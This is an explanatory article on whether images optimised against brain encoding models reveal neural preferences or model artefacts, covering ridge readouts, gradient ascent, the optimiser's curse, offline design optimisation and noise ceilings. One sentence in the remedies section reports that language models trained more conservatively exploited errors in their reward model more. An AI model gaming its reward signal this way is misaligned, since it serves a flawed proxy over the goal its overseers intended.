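# Do optimised images show what the brain prefers or what the model has learned? Checking synthetic stimuli against real responses

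## Predictive models of the brain and the images that maximise them

In visual neuroscience, an encoding model (or encoder) predicts how strongly a neuron, a brain region or a voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan) will respond to an image. Researchers can run the model on pictures that no animal or person has seen. They can also use it to compute an image by adjusting the pixels until the predicted response is as high as possible within stated limits, such as a fixed contrast. The result is usually called the most exciting image, or MEI.

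The method descends from an experiment in the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly to a bar of light at certain orientations and positions. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts its survey of computed images with that experiment. Hubel and Wiesel could try only the pictures they had. A computer can search far more images, but it relies on the model's predictions rather than the neuron's responses. A face-like shape in an image computed for a face area may be there because the area responds to faces, because the network inside the model learned from photographs full of faces, or because the image generator can produce little else.

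### What the recordings measure

A single neuron's response is usually its firing rate, the number of electrical impulses, or spikes, in a short window after the image appears. Electrodes detect spikes directly. Much of the work in mice uses calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent indicator brightens when a neuron fires, so a microscope can follow thousands of cells at once. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, used calcium imaging to record neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs for half a second each.

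Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures a blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal rather than neuronal firing. This signal depends on the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin in the blood. When neurons become more active, blood flow usually rises by more than their oxygen use, so deoxygenated haemoglobin falls and the signal rises. According to the fMRI review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, BOLD correlates better with local field potentials, which largely reflect input arriving at synapses, than with firing.

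Even the link between the BOLD signal and oxygen use is looser than textbooks suggest. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) found that oxygen metabolism moved the opposite way in about 40% of voxels with a significant BOLD change. Their participants were doing arithmetic and recalling memories, and the reversals were most common in the default mode network, outside the visual areas. The finding is a reason for care with fMRI in general, but the 40% figure may not hold for people looking at pictures.

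A voxel also pools the activity of many neurons. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* estimates that 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contain 16,000 to 24,000 of them. The image that maximises a voxel's response therefore need not produce the strongest response in any single neuron inside it.

### The visual areas

Visual information passes from the primary visual cortex along a chain of areas called the ventral stream. Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023), in *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, describe how receptive fields (the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect a neuron) grow along this chain, while responses become more complex and less sensitive to low-level changes in the image. Six areas recur in work on optimised images:

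- V1, the primary visual cortex, is the main cortical target of signals from the eye; many of its neurons respond to edges at one orientation.
- V4, an intermediate area, responds to curved contours, textures and other moderately complex patterns.
- Inferotemporal cortex (IT), near the top of the stream, responds to whole objects and to categories such as faces.
- The fusiform face area (FFA) responds more to faces than to other things.
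- The parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds more to places and scenes.
- The extrastriate body area (EBA) responds more to bodies and body parts.

Researchers locate the FFA, PPA and EBA separately in each person, with a short scan that compares responses to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. They often average the responses of all the voxels in an area and treat it as one unit, called a region of interest (ROI). In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) did this with four people, who each saw 185 images at least 20 times.

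### Building an encoding model

*Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex* describes the common two-stage design. A fixed nonlinear transformation turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a linear model turns the features into a predicted response. In most current work the first stage, the backbone, is a neural network already trained on another task, typically naming the objects in photographs. The second stage, the readout, is a set of weights fitted to the brain recordings. The design works partly because the network's hierarchy of layers resembles the brain's hierarchy of visual areas. Celeghin and colleagues report that early layers of such networks predict V1 best, intermediate layers V4, and late layers IT.

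Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) give a complete example in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. Their participants watched two hours of short film clips during fMRI. The researchers ran the same frames through Inception V3, a network trained to classify objects, and took features from 21 of its layers. They reduced each layer to about 5,000 features so that none would dominate, which left about 78,000 features per frame. Because the blood response lags behind the stimulus, they fitted the features at delays of two, four and six seconds.

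Two hours of film at one measurement every two seconds comes to about 3,600 data points, far fewer than the features. Ordinary regression has no single answer here, since countless sets of weights would fit the recordings equally well. Ridge regression settles the matter by penalising large weights. It minimises the squared prediction error plus α times the sum of the squared weights, and the solution is

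β̂ = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the features (one row per time point), y holds the measured responses of one voxel, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. Shinkle and Lescroart tried 15 values of α for each voxel, between 1 and 10¹⁰, and kept the one that best predicted portions of the data left out of the fit. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* gives two reasons for using a ridge penalty: it limits overfitting, and it copes with features that rise and fall together.

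Researchers then test the model on images not used to fit it, usually by measuring the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. They call the model a digital twin if it predicts responses well enough to stand in for the recorded neurons in simulated experiments.

For a new image x with features f(x), the predicted response is the weighted sum f(x)·β̂. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, interpret the weights as the voxel's tuning, meaning the combination of features that would drive it most. This combination is a point in feature space, and there may be no image that produces it exactly, so researchers have to search for an image that comes close.

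### Gradient ascent on an image

The search uses the usual training procedure of a neural network, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Shinkle and Lescroart ran this search for a whole brain region.

1. Start from a plain grey image.
2. Crop, rotate and rescale it slightly at random, pass it through the backbone and multiply the features by the readout weights.
3. Work backwards through the network to find how a small change in each part of the image would alter the result.
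4. Change the image a little in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat, 2,500 times in all.

Leaving out the random changes, and writing r(x) for the predicted response and ε for the step size, the basic rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂r(xₜ)/∂xₜ

With a linear readout, the gradient is the sum over all features j of β̂ⱼ ∂fⱼ/∂x. The brain recordings affect this sum only through the weights β̂, while ∂fⱼ/∂x, which describes how each feature changes with the pixels, comes entirely from the backbone.

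Shinkle and Lescroart standardised each region's weights and subtracted the average over their five target regions, so each image shows what sets its region apart from the other four. That is a sensible aim, but the result isn't the same as the image predicted to drive the region hardest.

### Why the search needs limits

Without added constraints, gradient ascent tends to produce images that look like noise to people. Nguyen and colleagues show an image, computed for the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier, that the network classifies as a bell pepper but a person sees as coloured noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, relate such patterns to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed to shift a network's output strongly. They attribute the noise partly to layers that skip pixels as they scan the image, which creates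 a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

An image prior is anything that restricts the search to certain images. The simplest is a limit on contrast. Without one, the search can often raise the predicted response just by increasing the pattern's contrast, well past the point where a real neuron's response would level off. Researchers can also favour smooth images by subtracting a term R(x) that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, or by blurring the image slightly after every step. These methods remove noise, but also some genuine sharp edges. The random shifts and rotations in the procedure above serve a related purpose by eliminating patterns that work only at one exact pixel alignment.

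A much stronger prior is a generative network G, trained to turn a short code h into a realistic picture. The search then adjusts the code:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε ∂r(G(hₜ))/∂hₜ

The optimisation can only reach images that the generator G can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) introduced this approach for artificial networks and got much more lifelike pictures, though its prior suited some network architectures better than others. Olah and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that it may be unclear what came from the model and what came from the prior.

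### Selecting a photograph instead

Researchers can avoid synthesis by running the encoding model over a large collection of photographs and keeping those with the highest predicted responses. Ratan Murty and colleagues screened about 3.5 million photographs for each region in this way, and also synthesised images with a generative network.

Selection uses only real pictures, which are closer to what the model was fitted on. Its weakness is that features in photographs tend to appear together. If the selected picture shows a bird on a branch, an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one can't tell whether the bird or the branch caused the response. Synthesis can in principle separate the two, but it isolates the cause of the model's output, and the neuron may respond to something else.

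Photographs may also evoke responses well below a neuron's maximum. Ding and colleagues used their model of mouse V1 to screen over 41 million crops of natural images, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the response predicted for a neuron's MEI. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Model-optimized stimuli* (2025), Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce likewise report that randomly chosen natural images often understate how strongly a neuron can respond, particularly in higher areas.

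### Five places a feature can come from

Suppose an image computed for the FFA contains an eye. The simplest explanation is that the FFA responds to eyes and the model has captured this.

The backbone could also be responsible. The search can use only features that the network computes, and Celeghin and colleagues note that networks rely more on texture than people do when classifying images. A patch of eye-like texture might therefore raise the prediction even where a person, or a person's FFA, would need more of a face.

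The readout can also introduce errors. If eyes and hairlines nearly always appear together in the images shown during recording, the data provide little evidence about which of them the region responds to, and ridge regression tends to divide the weight between correlated features. The optimised image may then include a hairline that has no effect on the FFA's response.

The image prior also affects the optimised image. A generator trained on photographs of animals and people tends to show an eye as part of a complete face, whether or not the rest of the face increases the response.

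Finally, the pictures used for fitting determine what the readout can learn. Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that a model built only on the categories of things in film clips also predicted responses in early visual areas, because categories and low-level features are correlated in films. When they added motion features, the categories kept their predictive power only in category-selective areas. Wang and Ponce found that encoders fitted to images from advanced generators overestimated the complexity of the features that neurons respond to. The influence of the fitting pictures has limits, however. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks trained directly on brain responses mostly kept a region's known preference even when the training pictures contained no examples of the preferred category.

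### Four claims about an optimised image

Papers often present an optimised image as "what the neuron wants". That phrase can cover four different claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The image drives the system.
2. It drives the system more than the natural images tested.
3. It is the best possible image.
4. Each visible feature in it matters to the system.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an image whose predicted response in the fusiform face area (FFA) is about four times that of a portrait photograph. Both values come from TRIBE v2, an encoding model of the human brain, and the work involved no new scans. The result is therefore a finding about the model, and a prediction alone doesn't establish what the brain prefers.

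A closed-loop test checks whether an image drives the system by presenting it to the same neurons or region it was made for and recording the response. Such tests were first run in mice and macaques in 2019. Shinkle and Lescroart scanned people viewing images they had synthesised and found that the FFA responded more to the images made for it than to those made for other regions. This supports the first claim and shows some selectivity. It does not test the second, because they compared the images only with other synthetic images, not with photographs.

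The second claim needs natural controls, which are photographs shown beside the optimised image, and its strength depends on how hard the researchers looked for good ones. Beating the best of several million photographs is much stronger evidence than beating a single portrait, which means little.

No experiment can test every image, so the claim that an image is the best possible always depends on the model and on the limits of the search. Gradient ascent may stop at a local peak, and a different contrast limit or generator may produce a different image. Recordings can only refute the claim, by revealing an image that evokes a stronger response.

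To test the fourth claim, researchers can change one feature at a time and see whether the response falls. Ding and colleagues instead looked for changes that keep the response high. For each neuron, they computed 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible in their pixels while keeping at least 85% of the MEI's predicted response. When shown to the mice, these images produced 75% of the measured response to the MEI, on average across 500 neurons. For many neurons, the images shared a structure in which the pattern in one part of the receptive field had to stay fixed, while the other part could contain almost any crop of a particular texture. The MEI of such a neuron shows one crop in fine detail, although the exact placement of its spots and lines has little effect on the response.

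## Theory: why a fitted model's best image can differ from the brain's

Let f(x) be a neuron's true average response to an image x, and f̂(x) the response that an encoding model predicts. The difference between them is the model's error e(x), so

f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x)

An image can have a high prediction because the neuron responds strongly to it or because the model overestimates the response. Maximising the prediction, f̂, favours both equally. Each step of gradient ascent follows ∇f + ∇e, the sum of the gradients of the true response and the model's error, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between them.

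Let x̂ be the image with the highest prediction and x* the image with the highest true response, within the same limits. Since f̂(x̂) is at least as high as f̂(x*), it follows that

e(x̂) − e(x*) ≥ f(x*) − f(x̂) ≥ 0

The error at the model's best image is therefore at least as high as the error at the brain's best image. By the same inequality, the brain's response to x̂ can fall short of its maximum by no more than the difference between the two errors. An error that is the same for every image doesn't change which image is best, so a shortfall can only come from errors that vary across the images the search can reach.

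### Choosing the top prediction from many photographs

Suppose that predictions and true responses are jointly normal across photographs, with a correlation of 0.6. Among 5,000 photographs, the highest prediction will be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean prediction. The expected true response to that photograph is only 0.6 × 3.7, or about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean response, give or take 0.8. This is a strong response, but about 70 of the 5,000 photographs would evoke a stronger one, and the strongest response would be about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean.

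Searching a larger library finds an image with a higher expected true response, but it also widens the gap between the predicted and true responses. With 3.5 million photographs, the number that Ratan Murty and colleagues screened, the top prediction would be about 5.1 and the expected true response about 3.1, if the normal distribution still held at such extreme values.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It proves that the highest estimate is too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its examples. If three options are all worth zero and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.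 With ten options it averages 1.54, and with thirty it averages around 2, according to a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The average overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007). The original figure was 0.22, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first reported as the true values move apart.

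The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the choice need not be bad. The photograph with the highest predicted response is still the best bet among the 5,000. But it is a mistake to treat that prediction as accurate, or to call the photograph the image the neuron responds to most strongly.

Whether the top prediction is too high depends on the scale of the model's predictions. If the true responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's prediction for each image is the true response plus independent noise, a correlation of 0.6 requires noise with a standard deviation of 1.33. The top prediction among 5,000 images is then about 6.1, but the expected true response to that image is 2.2, so 64% of the prediction is error. Multiplying every prediction by 0.36 leaves the ranking and the correlation unchanged but lowers the top prediction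 to 2.2, which matches the expected response.

The rescaled model is calibrated, meaning that the true responses to all images with a predicted response of v average v. Smith and Winkler's remedy similarly combines each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values, which pulls high estimates down. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst needs a source for that distribution. For an encoding model, the recordings provide it, and a regression fitted to plenty of data is roughly calibrated on images like those in its training set.

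That guarantee is an average over such images. It applies to a photograph chosen from the same kind of collection as long as the calibration holds at the extreme end of the range, where a real neuron's response may level off while the prediction keeps rising. A synthesised image falls outside the guarantee because it isn't drawn from the collection.

### Features that appear together

Suppose a neuron responds only to feature 1, so that f = z₁, where z₁ is the amount of that feature in the image. The backbone also computes a feature 2. Across photographs, the two features have a correlation of 0.95, and each has a standard deviation of 1. A researcher fits the readout with a heavy ridge penalty.

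As the penalty grows, the ridge weights become proportional to each feature's covariance with the response. Here those covariances are 1 and 0.95, so the weight splits almost equally between the features. The correlation between the prediction and the true response on new photographs is then

(1 + 0.95) / √(2 + 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.99

The researcher now looks for the best image under a limit on total energy, z₁² + z₂² ≤ 1. The model's optimum is z₁ = z₂ = 0.71, which puts half of the energy in feature 2, although that feature has no effect on the neuron. The neuron's response to this image is 0.71, whereas an image with all its energy in feature 1 would evoke a response of 1. The mistake is easy to miss because 0.71 is still a strong response. Anyone who assumes that the neuron prefers every feature in the image will wrongly conclude that it prefers feature 2.

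The loss grows with the number of correlated features. If there are ten, all correlated at 0.95, and the neuron uses only one, a model that weights them equally still predicts the neuron's responses with a correlation of 0.98. But the neuron's response to the model's best image drops to 1/√10, or 32%, of its attainable maximum. Shinkle and Lescroart's encoder had about 78,000 features, so this kind of error could be large, although most pairs of features will correlate at far less than 0.95.

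Ridge regression gives the best estimate of a neuron's weights under the prior assumption that they all come from the same normal distribution centred on zero. If neurons met this assumption and responded linearly to the features, the predictions would be right on average, even for synthesised images. The assumption fails for a neuron that uses only one feature out of ten.

More photographs of the same kind would help only slowly. The difference z₁ − z₂ has a standard deviation of 0.32 across photographs, so they contain little evidence about which feature matters. A few pictures that show one feature without the other would settle that question much faster.

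### Features that hardly vary in photographs

Take the same neuron, and add a feature 3 that it ignores. This feature is uncorrelated with feature 1 and has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across photographs. The fitted model is

f̂ = z₁ + 2z₃

The weight of 2 should be zero. But the wrong term varies by only 0.1 across photographs, so the correlation between prediction and truth is still 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

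If the search can raise each feature as far as 5, it will set both to 5. The predicted response is then 15 and the true response is 5. That is the highest true response possible, but the prediction is three times too high, and the image contains feature 3 at 100 times its usual standard deviation. If the two features instead share an energy limit, z₁² + z₃² ≤ 25, the search puts 80% of the energy into feature 3, and the true response falls to 2.2 out of a possible 5.

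Noise in the recordings can produce a weight like this. Without a penalty, the standard error of the weight on a feature uncorrelated with the others is about σ/(s√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the feature and n is the number of images. With 200 images and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.07 for feature 1 and 1.4 for feature 3.

A ridge penalty counters this, because it multiplies the weight on such a feature by s²/(s² + α/n). If α/n is 0.1, feature 1 keeps 91% of its weight and feature 3 keeps 2%. The same penalty spreads weight over correlated features, so tuning it to reduce one error increases the other. The protection against features that seldom vary largely disappears if the researcher first rescales all features to the same variance, as is common. The wrong weight then becomes 0.1 per standard deviation, and the penalty keeps 91%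 of it.

### Adversarial directions

The same thing happens in pixels, on a much larger scale. A small change δ to an image alters the error by about ∇e · δ. If the change has length ε and a random direction, its typical effect is ε‖∇e‖/√D, where D is the number of pixel values. A change of the same length along the gradient of the error has an effect of ε‖∇e‖, which is √D times as large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change along the gradient has nearly 400 times the effect of a random one.

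Gradient ascent follows the slope of the model's prediction, which includes the slope of its error. Photographs rarely differ from one another along precisely that direction, so a model can be accurate on thousands of them while its error rises steeply along it. Adversarial perturbations arise this way. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, found that accurate encoders of human visual areas are highly sensitive to such perturbations.

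A steep slope doesn't prove that the model is wrong, though, because a real neuron may also be very sensitive to some small changes. The calculation gives only ∇f̂, so recordings are needed to measure how much of that slope is also present in f.

### The same problem in protein and materials design

Engineers who design proteins and materials often fit a model to designs they have already measured, then use the model to search for a better design. This is called offline model-based optimisation, "offline" because they take no new measurements during the search. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (Brookes, Park and Listgarten, 2019) compares the problem to activation maximisation, which in machine learning means computing an input that strongly activates part of a network.

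Their simplest demonstration uses a one-dimensional function with two bumps. They trained a network on noisy samples from half of the input range. In the other half, the network's prediction kept rising where the true function fell to zero, so the design with the highest predicted value was worthless.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, ran a more realistic test with superconductors. They fitted a model to 21,263 materials and treated its output as the truth, so that they could check any new design. Then they trained three neural networks on simulated data resembling the worse 80% of the materials, and used six search methods to look for designs with a high critical temperature. Among the designs with the highest predictions, the typical error was between 7 and 30 kelvin for four of the methods, 148 kelvin for a fifth and 27,493 kelvin for the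 sixth. The two worst methods and two of the better ones had nothing to keep them near the training data, so an unrestricted search can produce very large errors but doesn't always.

Predictions with moderate error can still be useless for ranking. With the method of Brookes and colleagues, which stays near the data, the typical error was 17 kelvin, but predicted and true temperatures correlated at only 0.05 among the top designs.

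Plain gradient ascent can produce designs that are better or worse than the best in the training data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tested it on seven design problems, scoring the best of 128 proposed designs. For the body of an ant-like robot it scored 0.29, compared with 0.57 for the best design in the training data. For superconductors it scored 0.52, compared with 0.40. An encoding model's best image could likewise be better or worse than the best photograph shown during recording.

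Distance from the training data helps explain why a model's best image can differ from the brain's. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, studied how often a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They derived an upper bound on that rate, and one of its terms grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the training data. This term would remain even if the model fitted the training data perfectly. They conclude that in some cases no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions, but the bound alone doesn't establish this, since a high upper bound doesn't mean the errors must be large. Their experiment is better evidence that distance matters. They trained models on the worst 60% of points from a standard test function, and ranking errors rose with distance from the data for all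 three training methods.

### Remedies and what they depend on

Researchers can fit several models, called an ensemble, and maximise their average prediction. This works to the extent that the models make different errors. If the errors of M models have the same variance σ² and correlate at c, the error of the average has variance σ²(c + (1 − c)/M). With c = 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of models leaves 71% of the standard deviation of a single model's error. In the ant-robot problem, Trabucco and colleagues found that averaging raised the score from 0.29 to 0.45, and using the lowest prediction instead raised it to 0.48. Both scores were still below that of the best training design.

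Encoders built on the same backbone and fitted to the same recordings are likely to share many errors. In the example with features 1 and 2, every heavily penalised fit would split the weight in the same way, so all the encoders in the ensemble would make the same error.

**Uncertainty penalties.** A related approach maximises f̂(x) − κs(x), where s(x) measures how much the models' predictions differ and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This would work well for feature 3, because its weights would scatter by about 1.4 across unpenalised fits to resampled recordings. At a feature value of 5, the predictions would therefore scatter by about 7.

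The method works only if disagreement between the models tracks their error outside the training data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the two as typically highly correlated, but Fannjiang and Listgarten regard both predictions and uncertainty estimates as unreliable outside the training data. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) also warn in their review, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, that the uncertainty estimates of neural-network ensembles can be less reliable in practice than those of Gaussian processes, a statistical method that becomes too slow on large datasets. Even a high correlation may not be enough, because a search on the penalised score favours cases where the models agree despite a large error.

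**Limits on the search.** Brookes and colleagues train a generative model p(x) on the available designs and then look for designs that are probable under the distribution

p(x | S) ∝ P(S | x) p(x)

where S is the event that the design has the desired property. A design needs both a promising prediction and a reasonable probability under p(x). In a simulated protein problem with 5,000 training sequences, three methods without such a term ended up in regions where the predictions were wrong. Image generators do a similar job for encoding models.

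This assumes that the model is accurate near its training data and that a good solution exists there. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a trade-off in which a search has to stay close to the data for the model to be reliable, but has to leave it to find anything better. They also refit the model during the search, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the current candidates. Combining this refitting with the method of Brookes and colleagues raised the correlation among the top superconductor designs from 0.05 to 0.56. Refitting needs some training examples in the region the search is moving into. Without them, a few examples get nearly all the weight and the fit becomes noisy.

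Such a limit would rule out the extreme values of feature 3, but it would not reveal the mistake about feature 2. Suppose the search may use only combinations of features 1 and 2 that are reasonably common in photographs. The best permitted image for the neuron then has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.95, and the model's best image has z₁ = z₂ = 0.99. The neuron's response to the model's image is 99% of the permitted maximum, so the loss has almost disappeared. But even a perfect model would produce an image with a high value of feature 2, because the limit allows a high value of feature 1 only alongside a high value of feature 2.

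**Conservative training.** Trabucco and colleagues change the model instead of the search. During training they repeatedly run gradient ascent from known designs, then lower the model's predictions at the points it reaches and raise them on the real data. This scored 0.985 on average over seven problems, against 0.750 for plain gradient ascent and 0.852 for the better of the two ensembles. They prove that the predictions at points reached this way will not exceed the true values on average, if the penalty is strong enough and the true function doesn't change too steeply. The proof covers only searches no longer than those used in training.

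Smoothing the model is a milder option. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao and Nguyen, 2025) penalises sharp changes in the model and reports gains of up to 9.6%. Trabucco and colleagues caution that smoothing may not help if the true function isn't smooth.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited errors in their reward model more during a later stage of training.

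**New measurements at the optimum.** All of these methods estimate where the model is wrong. A closed-loop test measures f(x̂) directly, which gives the model's error at that point. For feature 3 this would be decisive, since the model predicts 15 and the neuron would respond at 5. The researcher can then add the measurement to the data, refit the model and search again. Kim and colleagues note that methods with access to new measurements deliberately sample uncertain regions, while offline methods avoid them.

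Correcting the model also depends on which images are tested. The neuron would respond strongly to an image with equal amounts of features 1 and 2, but recording that response would leave the wrong weights in place. An image with feature 1 alone would reveal the mistake, because the model predicts a weaker response to it than to the equal mixture, while the neuron would respond more strongly.

Measurements are noisy, so the optimiser's curse can return at this stage. If a researcher records responses to ten computed images that are equally effective and reports the highest response, it will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Showing that image again and reporting only the new trials removes the bias.

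## Correlation on held-out images: what prediction accuracy can establish

The usual check on an encoding model is the correlation between its predictions and the recorded responses to held-out images. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) computed this correlation for recordings, mostly from IT, in seven macaques. For each session, they fitted a ridge regression to each neuron's responses to a random three quarters of the photographs and tested it on the remaining quarter.

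If pᵢ is the prediction for held-out image i, yᵢ is the measured response, and p̄ and ȳ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The correlation equals 1 if the measured responses rise in an exact straight line with the predictions, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. Many papers report its square, r², instead, often as the median across neurons.

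### Noise and the noise ceiling

A neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image. Researchers average over repeated presentations, but some noise remains in the average, and it lowers the correlation even for a perfect model. Let S be the variance of the neuron's true average responses across images, N the variance from one presentation to the next, and n the number of presentations. A perfect model will have an r² of about

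S / (S + N/n)

Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated this case with 362 images, four presentations of each, and noise variance twice the signal variance. The perfect model's r² averaged 0.67, as the formula predicts.

Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, from the repeats. One method is to divide the presentations of each image in half and correlate the two sets of averages. In the simulated case, that correlation would be about 0.5. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), converts a half-to-half correlation h into the reliability of the full average, here 0.67. The highest correlation expected from a model is the square root of that reliability, 0.82. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* explains that the square root is used because two sets of recordings both contain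 noise, while a model's predictions contain none.

With fMRI, researchers often estimate the variances directly. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* used three responses to each image. The variance among responses to the same image gives N, and subtracting N from the total variance gives S.

Dividing r² by the reliability estimates what r² would be without noise. A common variant divides by the square of the reliability, which overcorrects. Pospisil and Bair tested this variant on noisy simulated data with a model whose true r² was 0.5, and the variant returned 1.04 on average. Madan and colleagues used it, so their absolute scores are probably too high. The error cancels, however, when they compare two sets of images with the same reliability.

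The correction can't give a useful estimate from very noisy recordings. For one neuron in a motion-sensitive area, Pospisil and Bair estimated a corrected r² of 0.59, with a confidence interval from 0 to 1. In Allen Institute data from mouse visual cortex, they found that the median ratio of signal variance to noise variance was only 0.01 to 0.02 with calcium imaging, compared with 0.12 to 0.19 with electrodes. At a ratio of 0.02, every image must be shown 50 times for even a perfect model to reach an r² of 0.5.

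### Why correlation doesn't depend on scale

Suppose a model predicts responses of 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second to three images, and the neuron fires at 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is exactly 1, because the measured response y is a linear function of the predicted response p, y = 4 + 0.1p. But the predicted responses to the best and worst images differ by 20 spikes per second, while the measured responses differ by only 2.

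Three other measures reveal the problem. The slope of measured on predicted responses is 0.1, when it should be 1. The error at the top of the range is 23 spikes per second, more than three times the actual response. Explained variance, computed from the prediction errors, is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = 1 − 750/2 = −374

A negative value means predicting the average response for every image would have been more accurate. Some papers instead use "explained variance" for the squared correlation, which is 1 here, so readers need to check which measure a paper reports.

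R² needs its own noise ceiling. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* found that R² depends more strongly on noise than the correlation does. If the noise left in the averages has the same variance as the signal, a perfect model reaches an R² of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.71. One remedy, included in Pospisil and Bair's comparison, is to subtract the noise variance from both the squared error and the total variance before taking their ratio.

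There can be good reasons to prefer correlation. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, compared responses to photographs shown for three seconds with responses to synthetic images shown for two. They chose correlation because longer presentations usually produce larger fMRI responses, and such a difference wouldn't affect it.

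A scale error shared by all images leaves their ranking unchanged, so it matters only for claims about response strength, such as the fourfold TRIBE v2 result for the FFA. Errors only at the top of the range are worse because they can change which image is chosen. Suppose a model predicts responses of 1 to 10 for ten images, and the neuron's actual responses match the first eight predictions but are only 7 and 6 for the last two. The correlation is still 0.91, but three other images evoke stronger responses than the one the model ranks first.

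### Photographs outside the training range

Held-out images can be more photographs from the same collection, images unlike those in the training set, or images produced by the optimisation itself. A random split tests only the first kind. Madan and colleagues also made harder splits from the same recordings. For each split, they ranked the photographs by one property (contrast, hue, saturation, brightness or colour temperature), fitted the model without the top quarter and tested it on that quarter.

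For all eight backbones, the r² on these photographs was between 20% and 66% of its value on a random split, depending on the backbone and the property. Across all the splits, accuracy fell as the average distance from each test photograph to the nearest training photograph grew (rank correlation −0.45). This agrees with the argument from offline optimisation that errors grow with distance from the data, although the test images were still ordinary photographs of objects, people and animals.

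Some of the drop may come from the test rather than the model. A set of high-contrast photographs may evoke a narrower range of responses than a random set, and a narrower range lowers the correlation by itself.

Encoders do not always lose accuracy on a new type of image. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* fitted encoders either to photographs or to one of four kinds of synthetic texture. They performed about equally well for every combination of training and test images. However, the textures were derived from the same photographs and matched many of their local statistics. Because V1 neurons respond to small patches of an image, the textures may have been less unusual for V1 than they look.

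### NSD-synthetic

The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) contains fMRI responses from eight people to more than 70,000 photographs, and many current encoders of the human brain rely on it. Gifford and colleagues scanned the same eight people again while they viewed 284 synthetic images, and released the results as NSD-synthetic. The images fall into eight classes:

- noise patterns
- greyscale natural scenes
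- the same scenes upside down, in pure black and white, or as line drawings
- scenes at reduced contrast
- scenes with partly scrambled phase, which breaks up shapes but keeps the mix of coarse and fine detail
- single words
- spiral gratings
- coloured noise

Each person's encoder used features from AlexNet, an early image-classification network, reduced to 250 dimensions. It was fitted to that person's responses to 9,000 photographs, then tested on 284 other photographs and on the 284 synthetic images. After correction for the noise ceiling, r² was lower on the synthetic images than on the photographs in both early and higher visual areas. Poor recordings were not the cause, because the image accounted for 36–80% of the variance in single responses to the synthetic images, compared with 20–60% for photographs.

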